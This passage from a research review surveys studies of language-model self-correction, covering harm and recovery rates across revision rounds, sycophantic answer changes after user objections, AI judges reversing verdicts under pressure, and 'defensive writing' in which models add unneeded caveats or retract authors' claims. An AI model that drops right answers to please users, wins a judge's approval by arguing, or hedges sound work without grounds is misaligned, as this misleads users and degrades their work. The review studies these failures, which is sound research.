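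Selection matters less when both conditions of an experiment start from the same selected answers. Reitich took 357 Python programs by Llama 3.2 that had passed their tests and had the model revise each under two conditions. The model broke 28 programs when its prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model, Mistral. Keeping only passing programs may have inflated both numbers, but it cannot explain the gap between them. The experiment does not show whether the added material would have helped to repair failing programs.

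### Predicting later rounds from the first

If the two rates are constant, estimating them from a single round is enough to predict accuracy in all the others. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from one round and compared the predicted accuracy curve with the accuracy they measured over five rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. Judged by eye, the predicted and measured curves matched closely.

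They also tested the claim that the limit does not depend on the starting point. By choosing the first answers themselves, they set Llama 3 8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. The prompt did matter, and when they asked "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell toward a limit below its starting level.

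Yang and colleagues usually prompted for a revision by repeating the question with the previous answer in view. Their results therefore support the arithmetic of the chain but are little evidence of whether criticism is useful. In a further test, they stopped revising each answer as soon as it was right, and accuracy rose toward 100%. This would eventually happen in any loop with a recovery rate above zero, including one that guesses.

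Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, so for any one question the chance of a repair should not depend on how many rounds have passed. But the average rates over many questions can change. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 have a 40% chance of repair in each round and the other 50 have none. The recovery rate is 20% in the first round. In the second, only 30 of the 80 remaining wrong answers are repairable, so the rate drops to 15%. In the third it is about 11%. A forecast based on the first round would overestimate later recoveries. Something similar happens to the harm rate, because the right answers most likely to be changed to wrong ones tend to change first. Yang and colleagues nevertheless found both rates nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B.

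Many loops keep earlier drafts in the prompt, and then even the rates for a single question may change. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions in the prompt lower accuracy, which suggests that recovery could get harder as failed attempts accumulate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own complete responses and, over successive rounds, became less able to recognise the correct ones that remained in the loop, which would raise the harm rate. Part of this decline could be another selection effect, since the model has probably already doubted any answer still in the loop. Overall, this loop still repaired more answers than it broke.

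Shrinking gains are not good evidence of whether the recovery rate is falling, because constant rates would also produce them. In the example that started at 90%, where the rates are constant, each round's change is three quarters the size of the one before. In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) ran up to five rounds of self-correction with 16 models on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. When the full history became too long, they fed back only the previous response. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.36%, mostly in the first two rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar plateau in both free-form and multiple-choice answers. Determining whether these plateaus come from a falling recovery rate or constant rates requires counting breakages and repairs in every round, with and without the history in view.

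### Whether the rates carry over

Harm and recovery rates depend on the whole procedure, including the prompt, the questions and whatever else the model sees. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's worked solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's, Mistral changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 80% of its wrong answers, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

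For Mistral, rates estimated on two batches of problems predicted accuracy on a third batch with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same. When Reitich tested the predictions on problems at a single complexity level, the average error was 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

Chaining different steps adds another difficulty, because multiplying their rates assumes that all right answers are equally likely to stay right in the second step, however they were reached. In Reitich's two-step procedure, Mistral answered with the help of Llama's solution, and then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. On a new batch of problems, the combined rates overestimated final accuracy on pairs of linear equations by 12 points. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced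 that error to under 2 points, but the error for the most complex arithmetic was still 6 points. A developer can use the chain to forecast a longer procedure, but only after measuring the rates on the kinds of tasks it will be used for.

### Which models gain and which lose

Across the 29 open models Zhang tested, one round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of inferring causes from correlations. Some models improved substantially. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs corrected 48% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points.

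The wording of the revision prompt affects how many correct answers models break and how many wrong ones they repair. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Average accuracy fell under all five prompts, and it fell least under a neutral request to double-check. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer increased breakages more than repairs.

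Stronger models may repair a smaller share of their mistakes, perhaps because their remaining mistakes are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 started at 66% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model started at 94% and repaired 16.7%. The comparison is weak because the second figure represents only about five repairs out of 30 errors. If the pattern is real, a highly accurate model has few errors to repair and also repairs a smaller share of them.

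In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) independently derived the same break-even rule as Reitich and tested newer models on three sets of reasoning questions. Repeated revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged, and lowered that of GPT-5 and the other models. In these tests, a harm rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

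That figure is unlikely to be a general threshold. The break-even harm rate is about 0.5% for a model with 95% accuracy and a 10% recovery rate, but the model in Zhang's tests that gained 6.5 points had a harm rate eight times as high. That model started at about 80% accuracy and corrected nearly half its errors.

Liu and Meng also show how quickly small harm rates add up. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones per round and lost 6.2 points of accuracy over repeated revision. When a prompt told it to verify the answer first, the harm rate fell to zero and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The gain was small because the model corrected so few of its wrong answers.

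### Answers that a program cannot read

All of these rates depend on a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text and usually counts a missing answer as wrong. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer but runs out of space before stating it, then states it in the revision. The program records a repair, although the model's conclusion never changed. If the revision is cut off instead, the program records harm.

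Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer:

total change = change among answers readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

One study tested models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 tests where unreadable answers were common, changes in whether an answer could be read accounted for more of the change in accuracy than changes in the answers themselves. Self-correction appeared to lower accuracy when the prompts tended to cut off the revision. With repaired prompts, most of the unreadable answers were first answers, and self-correction appeared to raise accuracy on the same questions.

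Answers that were readable both times are a selected group, so this breakdown alone cannot prove the cause. Chen and colleagues therefore took the reasoning the models had already written and forced them to state a readable answer from it. In the median test, this closed 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable answers. Two much larger models appeared to gain up to 27.5 points, but in all five of their tests, which were smaller, the change among readable answers was exactly zero.

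Some of Zhang's largest effects deserve the same suspicion. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but the first score is surprisingly low for that model on school mathematics. Scoring rules can also hide changes. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 432 cases, the program had kept the first answer by default because the model's output did not clearly indicate whether to keep or change it.

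Readability does not explain all of the lost accuracy. The smallest models that Chen and colleagues tested, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed answers that were readable both times, and often for the worse. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely did.

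## Revision toward agreement with a user or challenger

Harm and recovery rates show whether an answer became wrong or right, but not what it changed to. When someone has objected to the answer, this matters because a model that switches to the objector's preferred answer is agreeing with them, while one that switches to a different answer may only have been unsure of its first. Researchers often call both sycophancy, although the term strictly means changing an answer to match what a user seems to believe or want.

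The wording of an objection limits what an experiment can detect. "Are you sure?" may hint at doubt but states no view, and "That's wrong" rejects the current answer without offering a replacement. Either can lead the model to abandon its answer, but the model has to come up with the next one itself. Only a message such as "I think it's Canberra" gives the model an answer to agree with. Questions with two options are an exception, because rejecting one option implies that the other is correct.

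### The first experiments

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, and a simulated user challenges the answer with one of five scripted messages. If the model's reply contains no clear answer, the user asks for a final one. A program then compares the answers from before and after the challenge. On average across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17 points.

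None of the five messages named another answer, so on questions with more than two options, the 46% flip rate measures how often the models gave up an answer, not how often they adopted the user's. The loss of accuracy doesn't show that the models were agreeing with the user either, since random switching would also lower it. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones (30% against 10% for GPT-4), which suggests that they were unsure of some of the answers they changed.

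Some models also seemed to favour one label when they flipped. When asked whether a summary was consistent with its source, eight of the ten models flipped mostly from "consistent" to "inconsistent", and Laban and colleagues suggest that the models were being cautious. But the share of flips in each direction also depends on the first answers. If a model called 80 of 100 summaries consistent and then changed a random half of its answers, about 80% of its flips would be from "consistent" to "inconsistent", even though it preferred neither label.

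Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured apologies separately from changed answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. An apology for a right answer accepts the user's objection whether or not the model then changes its answer, so it is more direct evidence of deference than a changed answer.

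"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looks for a cause of this agreement in the human preference data that developers use to train assistants. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer truthful responses. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

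A changed answer shows sycophancy only if the first answer was stable, the new one matches the user's view, the result reflects the model more than the wording of the objection, and the objection wasn't a good reason to change. Several studies from 2026 test these assumptions.

### Whether the first answer was stable

A control that simply re-asks the question shows how much of the damage comes from selecting answers that were right at first. Tran (2026) ran this control in *Not One Belief*, using 200 trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first answers were the same in every condition, 119 right and 81 wrong, and only the user's second message varied.

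| User's second message | Right answers made wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers made right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure of an error | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

The first message may have discouraged changes, so "Again, briefly." is the better control. Its harm rate was 10%, compared with 60% for the bare objection, so re-asking accounts for only about a sixth of the harm. This could be an underestimate, because the model could see its previous answer and always chose the most probable next word, both of which make repetition more likely.

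*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that 49 versions of various models had all answered correctly. When asked the same questions again, nearly all the versions got at least 98% right, so selecting questions they had first answered correctly also explains little of the much larger changes that followed objections.

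### Whether the answer moved toward the user's

In Tran's experiment, a user objection that offered no answer reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 30%, an effect he describes as added randomness. When the user stated an answer, the changes became directional. Stating the right answer led to 57 corrected errors, nearly five times as many as the objection alone.

The bare objection turned 71 right answers wrong, and the wrong suggestion turned 77 wrong. Counting only these changes would hardly distinguish the two, although only the wrong suggestion gave the model an answer to adopt. Ten such changes also followed a right suggestion, but most of them are probably scoring errors. In a similar condition, a looser check would already have accepted the first answer in at least 80% of such cases.

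When the message gave the right answer, also telling the model it was wrong raised the number of wrong answers it corrected only from 57 to 65. When the message suggested a wrong answer, the model abandoned 30 right answers if the message also challenged it, far fewer than if the message only stated the wrong answer.

The general pattern held across other small models and sets of short factual questions. Models corrected between 48 and 116 errors out of 200 questions when the user gave the right answer, but at most 11 when they were asked again. Some models also accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones. Phi-4 accepted 50 corrections on the trivia questions but gave up only 8 right answers when the user argued for a wrong one.

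SycEval reported that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined this comparison in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. An objection that comes before the model's answer has to suggest an answer, but at the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the objection that came afterwards did not. The comparison therefore varied both the timing of the objection and the presence of a suggested answer, which could have distorted the benchmark's results.

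Gupta and colleagues added a condition that the original comparison lacked, where the objection comes after the answer and names an alternative. They measured how often the final answer matched the user's suggestion. For Qwen2.5-3B, the original comparison gave a gap of 31.4 points in favour of early objections. Naming an answer accounted for +45.7 points of this gap and timing for −14.3, so early objections were less effective than late ones when both named an answer. The timing effect reversed in this way in three of the five comparisons, and both exceptions came from Qwen3-4B.

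In their results with Llama 3.1 8B on open-ended questions, naming an answer raised the match rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two mild levels, but by only a few points at the two stronger levels, where SycEval's own late objections already named an answer. All of this evidence comes from small open models, while SycEval tested commercial ones, so the size of the error in SycEval's published figures is unknown.

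### How much depends on the wording

Objections that name no answer can have very different effects. Blank and colleagues tried eleven, including "Are you sure?", a claim that a textbook disagrees, and a demand that the model correct itself. Depending on the objection, the final version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, changed between 0.0% and 94.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, with an average of 33%. The average was 94.5% for six messages that named a wrong answer.

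Averaging over eleven messages is better than using one, but the result still depends on which eleven the researchers chose. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because the ranking stayed mostly the same when the messages named an answer. A single prompt can still favour one model over another. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to reply with only a letter out of the objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

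The instruction's wording also changed slightly in that test. In a cleaner test, they moved an identical instruction between the objection and the question. Llama 3.1 8B gave way 5.1 percentage points less often when the instruction was in the question, while Qwen3-4B showed no meaningful change. For Llama, nearly all of the effect came from right answers, which a rate pooled across right and wrong answers would not show. It abandoned 54.7% of its right answers with the instruction in the objection and 42.8% with it in the question, but it corrected wrong answers about as often either way.

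Blank and colleagues' training experiments give another reason to measure the two kinds of flip separately. One stage of OLMo 3's training used pairs of responses, with one marked as better. This stage raised the model's average flip rate from 12% to 32% under objections that named no alternative answer. Under objections that named a wrong answer, the rate stayed near 97%, though it had little room to rise.

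They then trained another version with many of the pairs reversed, so that it learned to prefer a small model's responses to a large model's. Its flip rate fell to 0.6% when the user objected without naming an answer, but it still gave way 82% of the time when the user named a wrong one. A test that used only the first kind of objection would have made this model look almost immune to pressure.

The cause of the original increase is also less obvious than one might expect from Sharma and colleagues' work. An automatic judge rated the preferred responses in OLMo's data no more agreeable than the rejected ones, and the data contained no clear examples of a model giving up a right answer under pressure. But the large model that wrote many of the preferred responses was much more likely to flip than the small model that wrote the rejected ones. OLMo seems to have learned this difference from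 many ordinary responses, so removing openly sycophantic examples would not have prevented the increase.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

A user's objection is weak evidence of an error if people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model assigns its answer a 90% chance of being right and the next-best option a 6% chance. If an objection is three times as likely after a wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 75%. Its answer is still five times as likely as the next-best option, so the model should express more doubt but keep its answer.

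If a model gives its answer a 90% chance of being right and the runner-up 6%, an objection that names no alternative justifies switching only if it is more than 15 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, since 90 / 6 = 15. If the two options started at 40% and 35%, a ratio of 1.15 would be enough. The same objection can therefore justify a flip on one question and not on another. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants abandoned right answers even when they had stated high confidence, which counts against this defence of flipping, although a model's stated confidence may not be reliable.

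An objection that names an alternative can justify a change more easily, because it is evidence for that answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models respond to such claims as information, and that sycophancy occurs when models give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, then attributed the same wrong answer to different sources.

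Experts, reference works and search tools influenced the models much more than users did, and the models followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. A reasonable reader would behave the same way, even though the claims were false. But the models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than the same claim from a neutral third party.

To test whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues sometimes told them that the user would see the answer and sometimes that only a private grader would. The wrong suggestion was about equally effective in both cases. This is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, because a habit learned from users' approval could persist when no user will see the answer.

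The difference between resistance to users and a general reluctance to change answers matters when developers try to reduce sycophancy. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus also accepted answers from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so some of its resistance to users comes from that general reluctance. Prompts that discouraged deference to users also made the models less willing to accept trustworthy sources.

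Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained small open models to resist pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model used evidence to correct wrong answers by about 50 points. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, since training the model to both resist pressure and use evidence improved both skills on three of its four datasets.

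Before training, the four models corrected an average of 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note containing useful evidence. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, every model's correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, which complicates the idea that models simply defer to users. *BASIL* (2025) proposes comparing a model's change of belief with Bayes' rule to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating when the right answer is unknown.

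### Judges under pressure

Developers also use language models as judges, to decide whether a response is safe or how good it is. If a judge changes its verdict when challenged, a model revising its work to satisfy that judge may win approval by arguing instead of improving the work. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, with challenges ranging from mild doubt to a false claim that three reviewers disagreed.

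Without pressure, each judge changed an average of between 2% and 9% of its verdicts when the question was repeated, a random string was added to the prompt or the order of two arguments was reversed. A single challenge changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, at least five times their rates without pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 7% of its verdicts when challenged, close to what random variation would produce.

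With up to ten challenges in a row, the judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts, or 62% to 91% when the challenger was an AI persuader that adapted its arguments. These totals are less comparable with the rates for simple repetition because each judge had up to ten chances to flip. The persuader figures are also on the high side because an item counted as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. The items were also unusually hard. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the hard sample.

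Between 56% and 63% of the flips under scripted pressure moved away from the reference label. The pressure therefore made the judges less accurate on average, but this doesn't show that they were biased toward wrong verdicts. With two possible verdicts, a flip always makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. If a judge is right on 60% of items and flips at random, about 60% of its flips will move away from the reference label.

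The direction of the flips depended on the scale. Judges choosing between two labels moved more often toward the stricter one, such as "unsafe", while judges using a five-point scale moved more often toward leniency. Each challenge opposed the judge's verdict, so the challenges did not favour either side. The difference may reflect the judges' own tendencies, but an uneven mix of first verdicts could also produce it, as in the summary task. Separate flip rates for strict and lenient first verdicts would help distinguish these explanations.

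### Pushing in both directions

In most of these experiments, the user pushes each answer in only one direction. If the user argues for B and the model changes from A to B, it may be following the user, or it may have been likely to change anyway. A mirrored design also has the user argue for A on the same question, in a separate condition. If the model follows the user, its answers move in opposite directions in the two conditions. If it tends toward one answer regardless of the user, they move in the same direction in both. If its answers are unstable, they change in ways unrelated to the user's view.

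Sharma and colleagues asked assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Feedback on the same text became more positive when users said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it. A general tendency toward praise or criticism cannot explain both changes, so this test provides stronger evidence of sycophancy than a changed answer after a user asks "Are you sure?"

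Shapira and colleagues compared the influence of a user and an outside source by having them support different wrong answers to the same question. They then swapped the answers so that neither side benefited from having the more tempting one. When the models changed their answers, they more often switched to the answer supported by whichever party the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

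Comparing how often a model adopts right and wrong suggestions can mislead if the two kinds are offered on different questions. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B adopted 77.8% of right suggestions and 43.5% of wrong ones. This could mean that it recognises good answers, but the right suggestions came on questions it had initially got wrong, where it was probably less certain and easier to sway. Suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one on those same questions would separate the two explanations.

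Mirrored tests can also show that cues sway judges mainly in one direction. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added seven kinds of favourable or unfavourable cues, such as appeals to majority opinion, to 4,500 samples. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores from all seven judges, by 0.35 to 0.65 standard deviations. Only one kind of favourable cue clearly raised scores. Two lowered them, including the favourable appeal to majority opinion, and the rest had almost no effect.

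The same pattern remained when stricter instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale does not by itself explain it. The judges would have seemed to follow whatever they were told if the test had used only unfavourable cues, and hard to influence if it had used only favourable ones.

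## Revision toward caution and weaker claims

A model can weaken its claims in anticipation of criticism. It usually does this by hedging, which means wording a claim with less commitment. Hedges include words such as "may" and "suggests", as well as statements of where a claim applies.

Hedging is normal in science, and a good caveat is useful to the reader. Suppose a team tested a translation program only on news articles and found it more accurate than its rivals. Adding "on news articles" to the claim states a real limit. If the team's material contains nothing about tuning, adding that the rivals may have needed more tuning is an ungrounded qualification, a caveat or doubt that nothing in the material given to the writer supports. An ungrounded qualification may still be true.

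### Measuring defensive writing

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, use "defensive writing" for changes that narrow or question an author's claims without such support. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped write them. Eight GPT versions from OpenAI and four models from other developers each revised every paragraph once. The researchers gave the models only the paragraph and a note on its place in the paper, and asked for a version that would hold up under peer review.

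Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acted as the coder. It compared each sentence with the original paragraph, without knowing who had written the sentence. Three kinds of sentence counted as ungrounded qualifications: statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the original did not contain, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". The main measure was

rate = 100 × sentences with an ungrounded qualification / total words

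The coder also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded what each revision did to them. A revision softens a claim if it makes the claim more tentative or limits it to the tested settings. It retracts a claim if it states that the claim, as originally stated, is false or unproven.

The rate was 0.04 in the authors' own paragraphs, 0.02 in GPT-4o's revisions, 0.29 in GPT-5.5's, and 0.94 in GPT-6 Astra's. Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Among other developers' models, the rate ranged from 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.23 for Grok 4.7. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with high reasoning effort, which might explain some of the difference from older versions. That setting can't explain the rise from 0.07 for GPT-5.1 to 0.94 for Astra, because both used it.

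When the researchers planted sentences of known types in the authors' paragraphs, the coder recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the claims and genuine limitations. But the test may have been easy because the surrounding text was unchanged. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed the change in 12 of 73 passages when the rest of the text was unchanged and in 60 of 77 when another model had reworded it.

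With a checklist that told it to look for changed qualifiers, DeepSeek wrongly approved only 1 of 78. Liao and colleagues' coding instructions were closer to the checklist, because they defined each label and required a decision on every sentence. If the coder missed any ungrounded qualifications, the true rates would also be higher. A second coder, Qwen3-32B, also gave Astra the highest rate.

### Polishing and revising for review

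Rewriting of any kind might add caveats, so Liao and colleagues also had the models polish the same paragraphs. Like a re-asking control, this polish-only control has the model produce a new version without giving it a reason to doubt the claims. All 12 models had rates between 0.02 and 0.06, and Astra's was 0.03. Telling the models that the paragraph was for a leading conference made no difference when they were asked to polish it.

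Among the prompts that mentioned review or acceptance, the one asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the largest effect. Under this prompt, even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications, and Astra retracted 9.5% of the authors' claims. When asked to maximise the chance of acceptance, Astra retracted only 0.8%. The models seem to have responded more to expected criticism than to the importance of acceptance.

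Astra also softened claims when the prompt did not mention a reviewer. When asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, it had a rate of 0.61, compared with 0.77 in a new run of the peer-review prompt. When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it had a rate of 0.39. That request allowed Astra to strengthen timid claims as well as weaken bold ones, but it still softened 31% of the claims. Both prompts mentioned a conference submission, which implies review, but so did one of the polishing prompts, which had no effect. The request to check the claims therefore probably matters more than the implied review.

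### Three rounds of self-review

To see whether caution builds up over rounds, Liao and colleagues ran a loop in which the model wrote a peer review of the current paragraph and then revised the paragraph to address the review. In the control loop, the model polished the paragraph each round. The coder compared each version with the authors' original.

| Loop and model | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | Qualifications per paragraph, round 3 | Claims retracted (%), rounds 1 → 2 → 3 |
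|---|---|---|---|
| Review and revise: GPT-5.5 | 0.95 → 1.23 → 1.10 | 3.8 | 10.8 → 14.5 → 10.2 |
| Review and revise: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.42 → 1.62 → 1.44 | 5.2 | 18.3 → 24.3 → 19.1 |
| Review and revise: GPT-6 Astra | 1.87 → 1.61 → 1.67 | 5.2 | 25.3 → 21.4 → 17.4 |
| Review and revise: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 → 0.64 → 0.70 | 2.2 | 1.2 → 2.5 → 4.6 |
| Polishing only: GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 → 0.07 → 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 → 0.2 |
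| Polishing only: GPT-6 Astra | 0.04 → 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Polishing only: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 → 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.2 → 0.2 |

For every model in the review loop, the first round produced at least three quarters of the rise from the originals' rate of 0.04 to the rate in round three. After the first round, the GPT models' rates fluctuated without rising steadily, while Claude's kept rising slowly.

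The number of qualifications per paragraph kept growing because the paragraphs got longer. Astra's paragraphs averaged 248 words after the first round and 312 after the third. Over the same period, its qualifications fell from 1.87 to 1.67 per 100 words but rose from 4.6 to 5.2 per paragraph. The authors' original paragraphs averaged 128 words, so readers of the final version had far more text to read, as well as more caveats.

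The fall in Astra's retraction rate is also misleading, because it didn't restore the authors' claims. The share of claims missing from its revisions rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the third. If we subtract the softened, retracted and missing claims, the share left at full strength fell from about 40% to 28%. For Claude, that share fell from 70% to 47%, while in the polish-only loops about 90% of the claims survived all three rounds. Caution explains only part of this loss. When Liao and colleagues read 12 of the missing claims, they found that the model had replaced about a third with a disclaimer and had dropped about half while turning the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

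The prompt made some weaker claims likely. It told the model to address the criticisms but forbade new results, analyses and citations, so the model could do little except reword, qualify or cut. Each model also wrote its own reviews, so the GPT models may have retracted more claims than other developers' models because their reviews were harsher. Giving every model the same reviews would show whether the difference remains when the criticism is the same.

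### Whether the caution is warranted

Drift toward weaker claims could be an improvement if the authors had overstated their results. To check whether they had, two doctoral students compared Astra's revisions from the prompt about a reviewer's likely concerns with the full papers. The students worked independently and did not know which model or prompt had produced each text. They examined 58 claims, including all 46 that the coder had marked as retracted.

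Both students found that Astra had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and disagreed or chose another verdict on the other 10. The warranted changes included all 20 to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted by the paper, and the unnecessary ones included all four to claims that both considered supported.

In one case, caution was warranted because the authors had attributed a good result to the simplicity of datasets with short sentences, but had never separated sentence length from the datasets' other features. In another, caution was unnecessary. Astra wrote that authorship and length alone did not establish that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more, but the paper's readability scores confirmed that they do.

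The students called fewer changes retractions than the coder did. Both applied the label to only 18 of the changes, and they judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. The retraction percentages in the table may therefore be too high, but the difference between the review and polish-only loops is too large for this to explain.

The added qualifications did worse. The sample had 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 of which Astra wrote. Both students considered 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification was correct but added nothing for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. The sample was deliberately chosen to include more vague limits and new doubts than Astra normally writes, so 60% is not an estimate of the overall redundant share.

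Liao and colleagues conclude that Astra's retractions mostly correct overstated claims, while most of the added qualifications are unnecessary. The evidence supports this for one model under one prompt, with two annotators. Nobody checked the later rounds of the loop against the papers. A model may correct the worst overstatements first and then weaken sound claims, but the share of surviving claims would fall in the same way if the later rounds were still correcting overstatements.

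The check would be difficult to automate. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge each paper's claims against a summary of its methods and results. Two other students reviewed 12 claims that the model had labelled overstated or contradicted, and none of those labels had both students' agreement.

### AI reviewers and human readers

Two AI reviewers preferred the cautious revisions. On a scale of 1 to 10, paragraphs revised to address a reviewer's concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall than polished versions by the same model. Those revisions also differed in other ways, so Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications and then had the trimmed versions reviewed. Across 144 pairs, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12.

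Part of that fall may come from lost content, since the score fell by 1.24 points where trimming removed the most text and by 0.41 where it removed the least. The instructions also asked whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, so reviewers should reward a claim that stays close to that evidence. Rewarding caveats that a careful reader doesn't need is harder to justify. Reviews that criticised a GPT model's revision as too cautious still scored it higher on average than the polished version.

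Four senior doctoral students read 20 of Astra's paragraphs, half in the polished version and half in the cautious one. On seven-point scales, they rated the cautious versions lower for ease of reading (5.05 versus 5.75) and higher for effort required (3.60 versus 2.55). They also thought the cautious versions sounded less certain, as they should when a revision correctly weakens a claim. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether understanding suffered. The AI reviewers had rated the cautious versions as clearer.

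AI reviewers sometimes score papers lower for hedging. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in more confident and less confident language while trying to keep the content the same. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions and changed nothing else, all three reviewers they tested gave lower scores.

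The two results may differ because one set of reviewers saw a single paragraph and the other saw the whole paper. A single paragraph contains little evidence for a bold claim, so a caveat brings the claim closer to what the paragraph supports. When reviewers can read the evidence in the whole paper, adding "may" and "appears" throughout adds nothing to it. The hedged papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. A loop that revises to satisfy an AI reviewer could therefore drift toward caution or confidence, depending on what that reviewer rewards.

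### Rewriting that makes claims stronger

The polish-only control shows that polishing adds no ungrounded qualifications, but polishing may still change the strength of claims. A model that changes "may reduce errors" to "reduces errors" strengthens the claim without adding a qualification, and the softening and retraction rates miss this change because they measure only weakening. Studies that measure changes in both directions often find that ordinary rewriting makes claims stronger.

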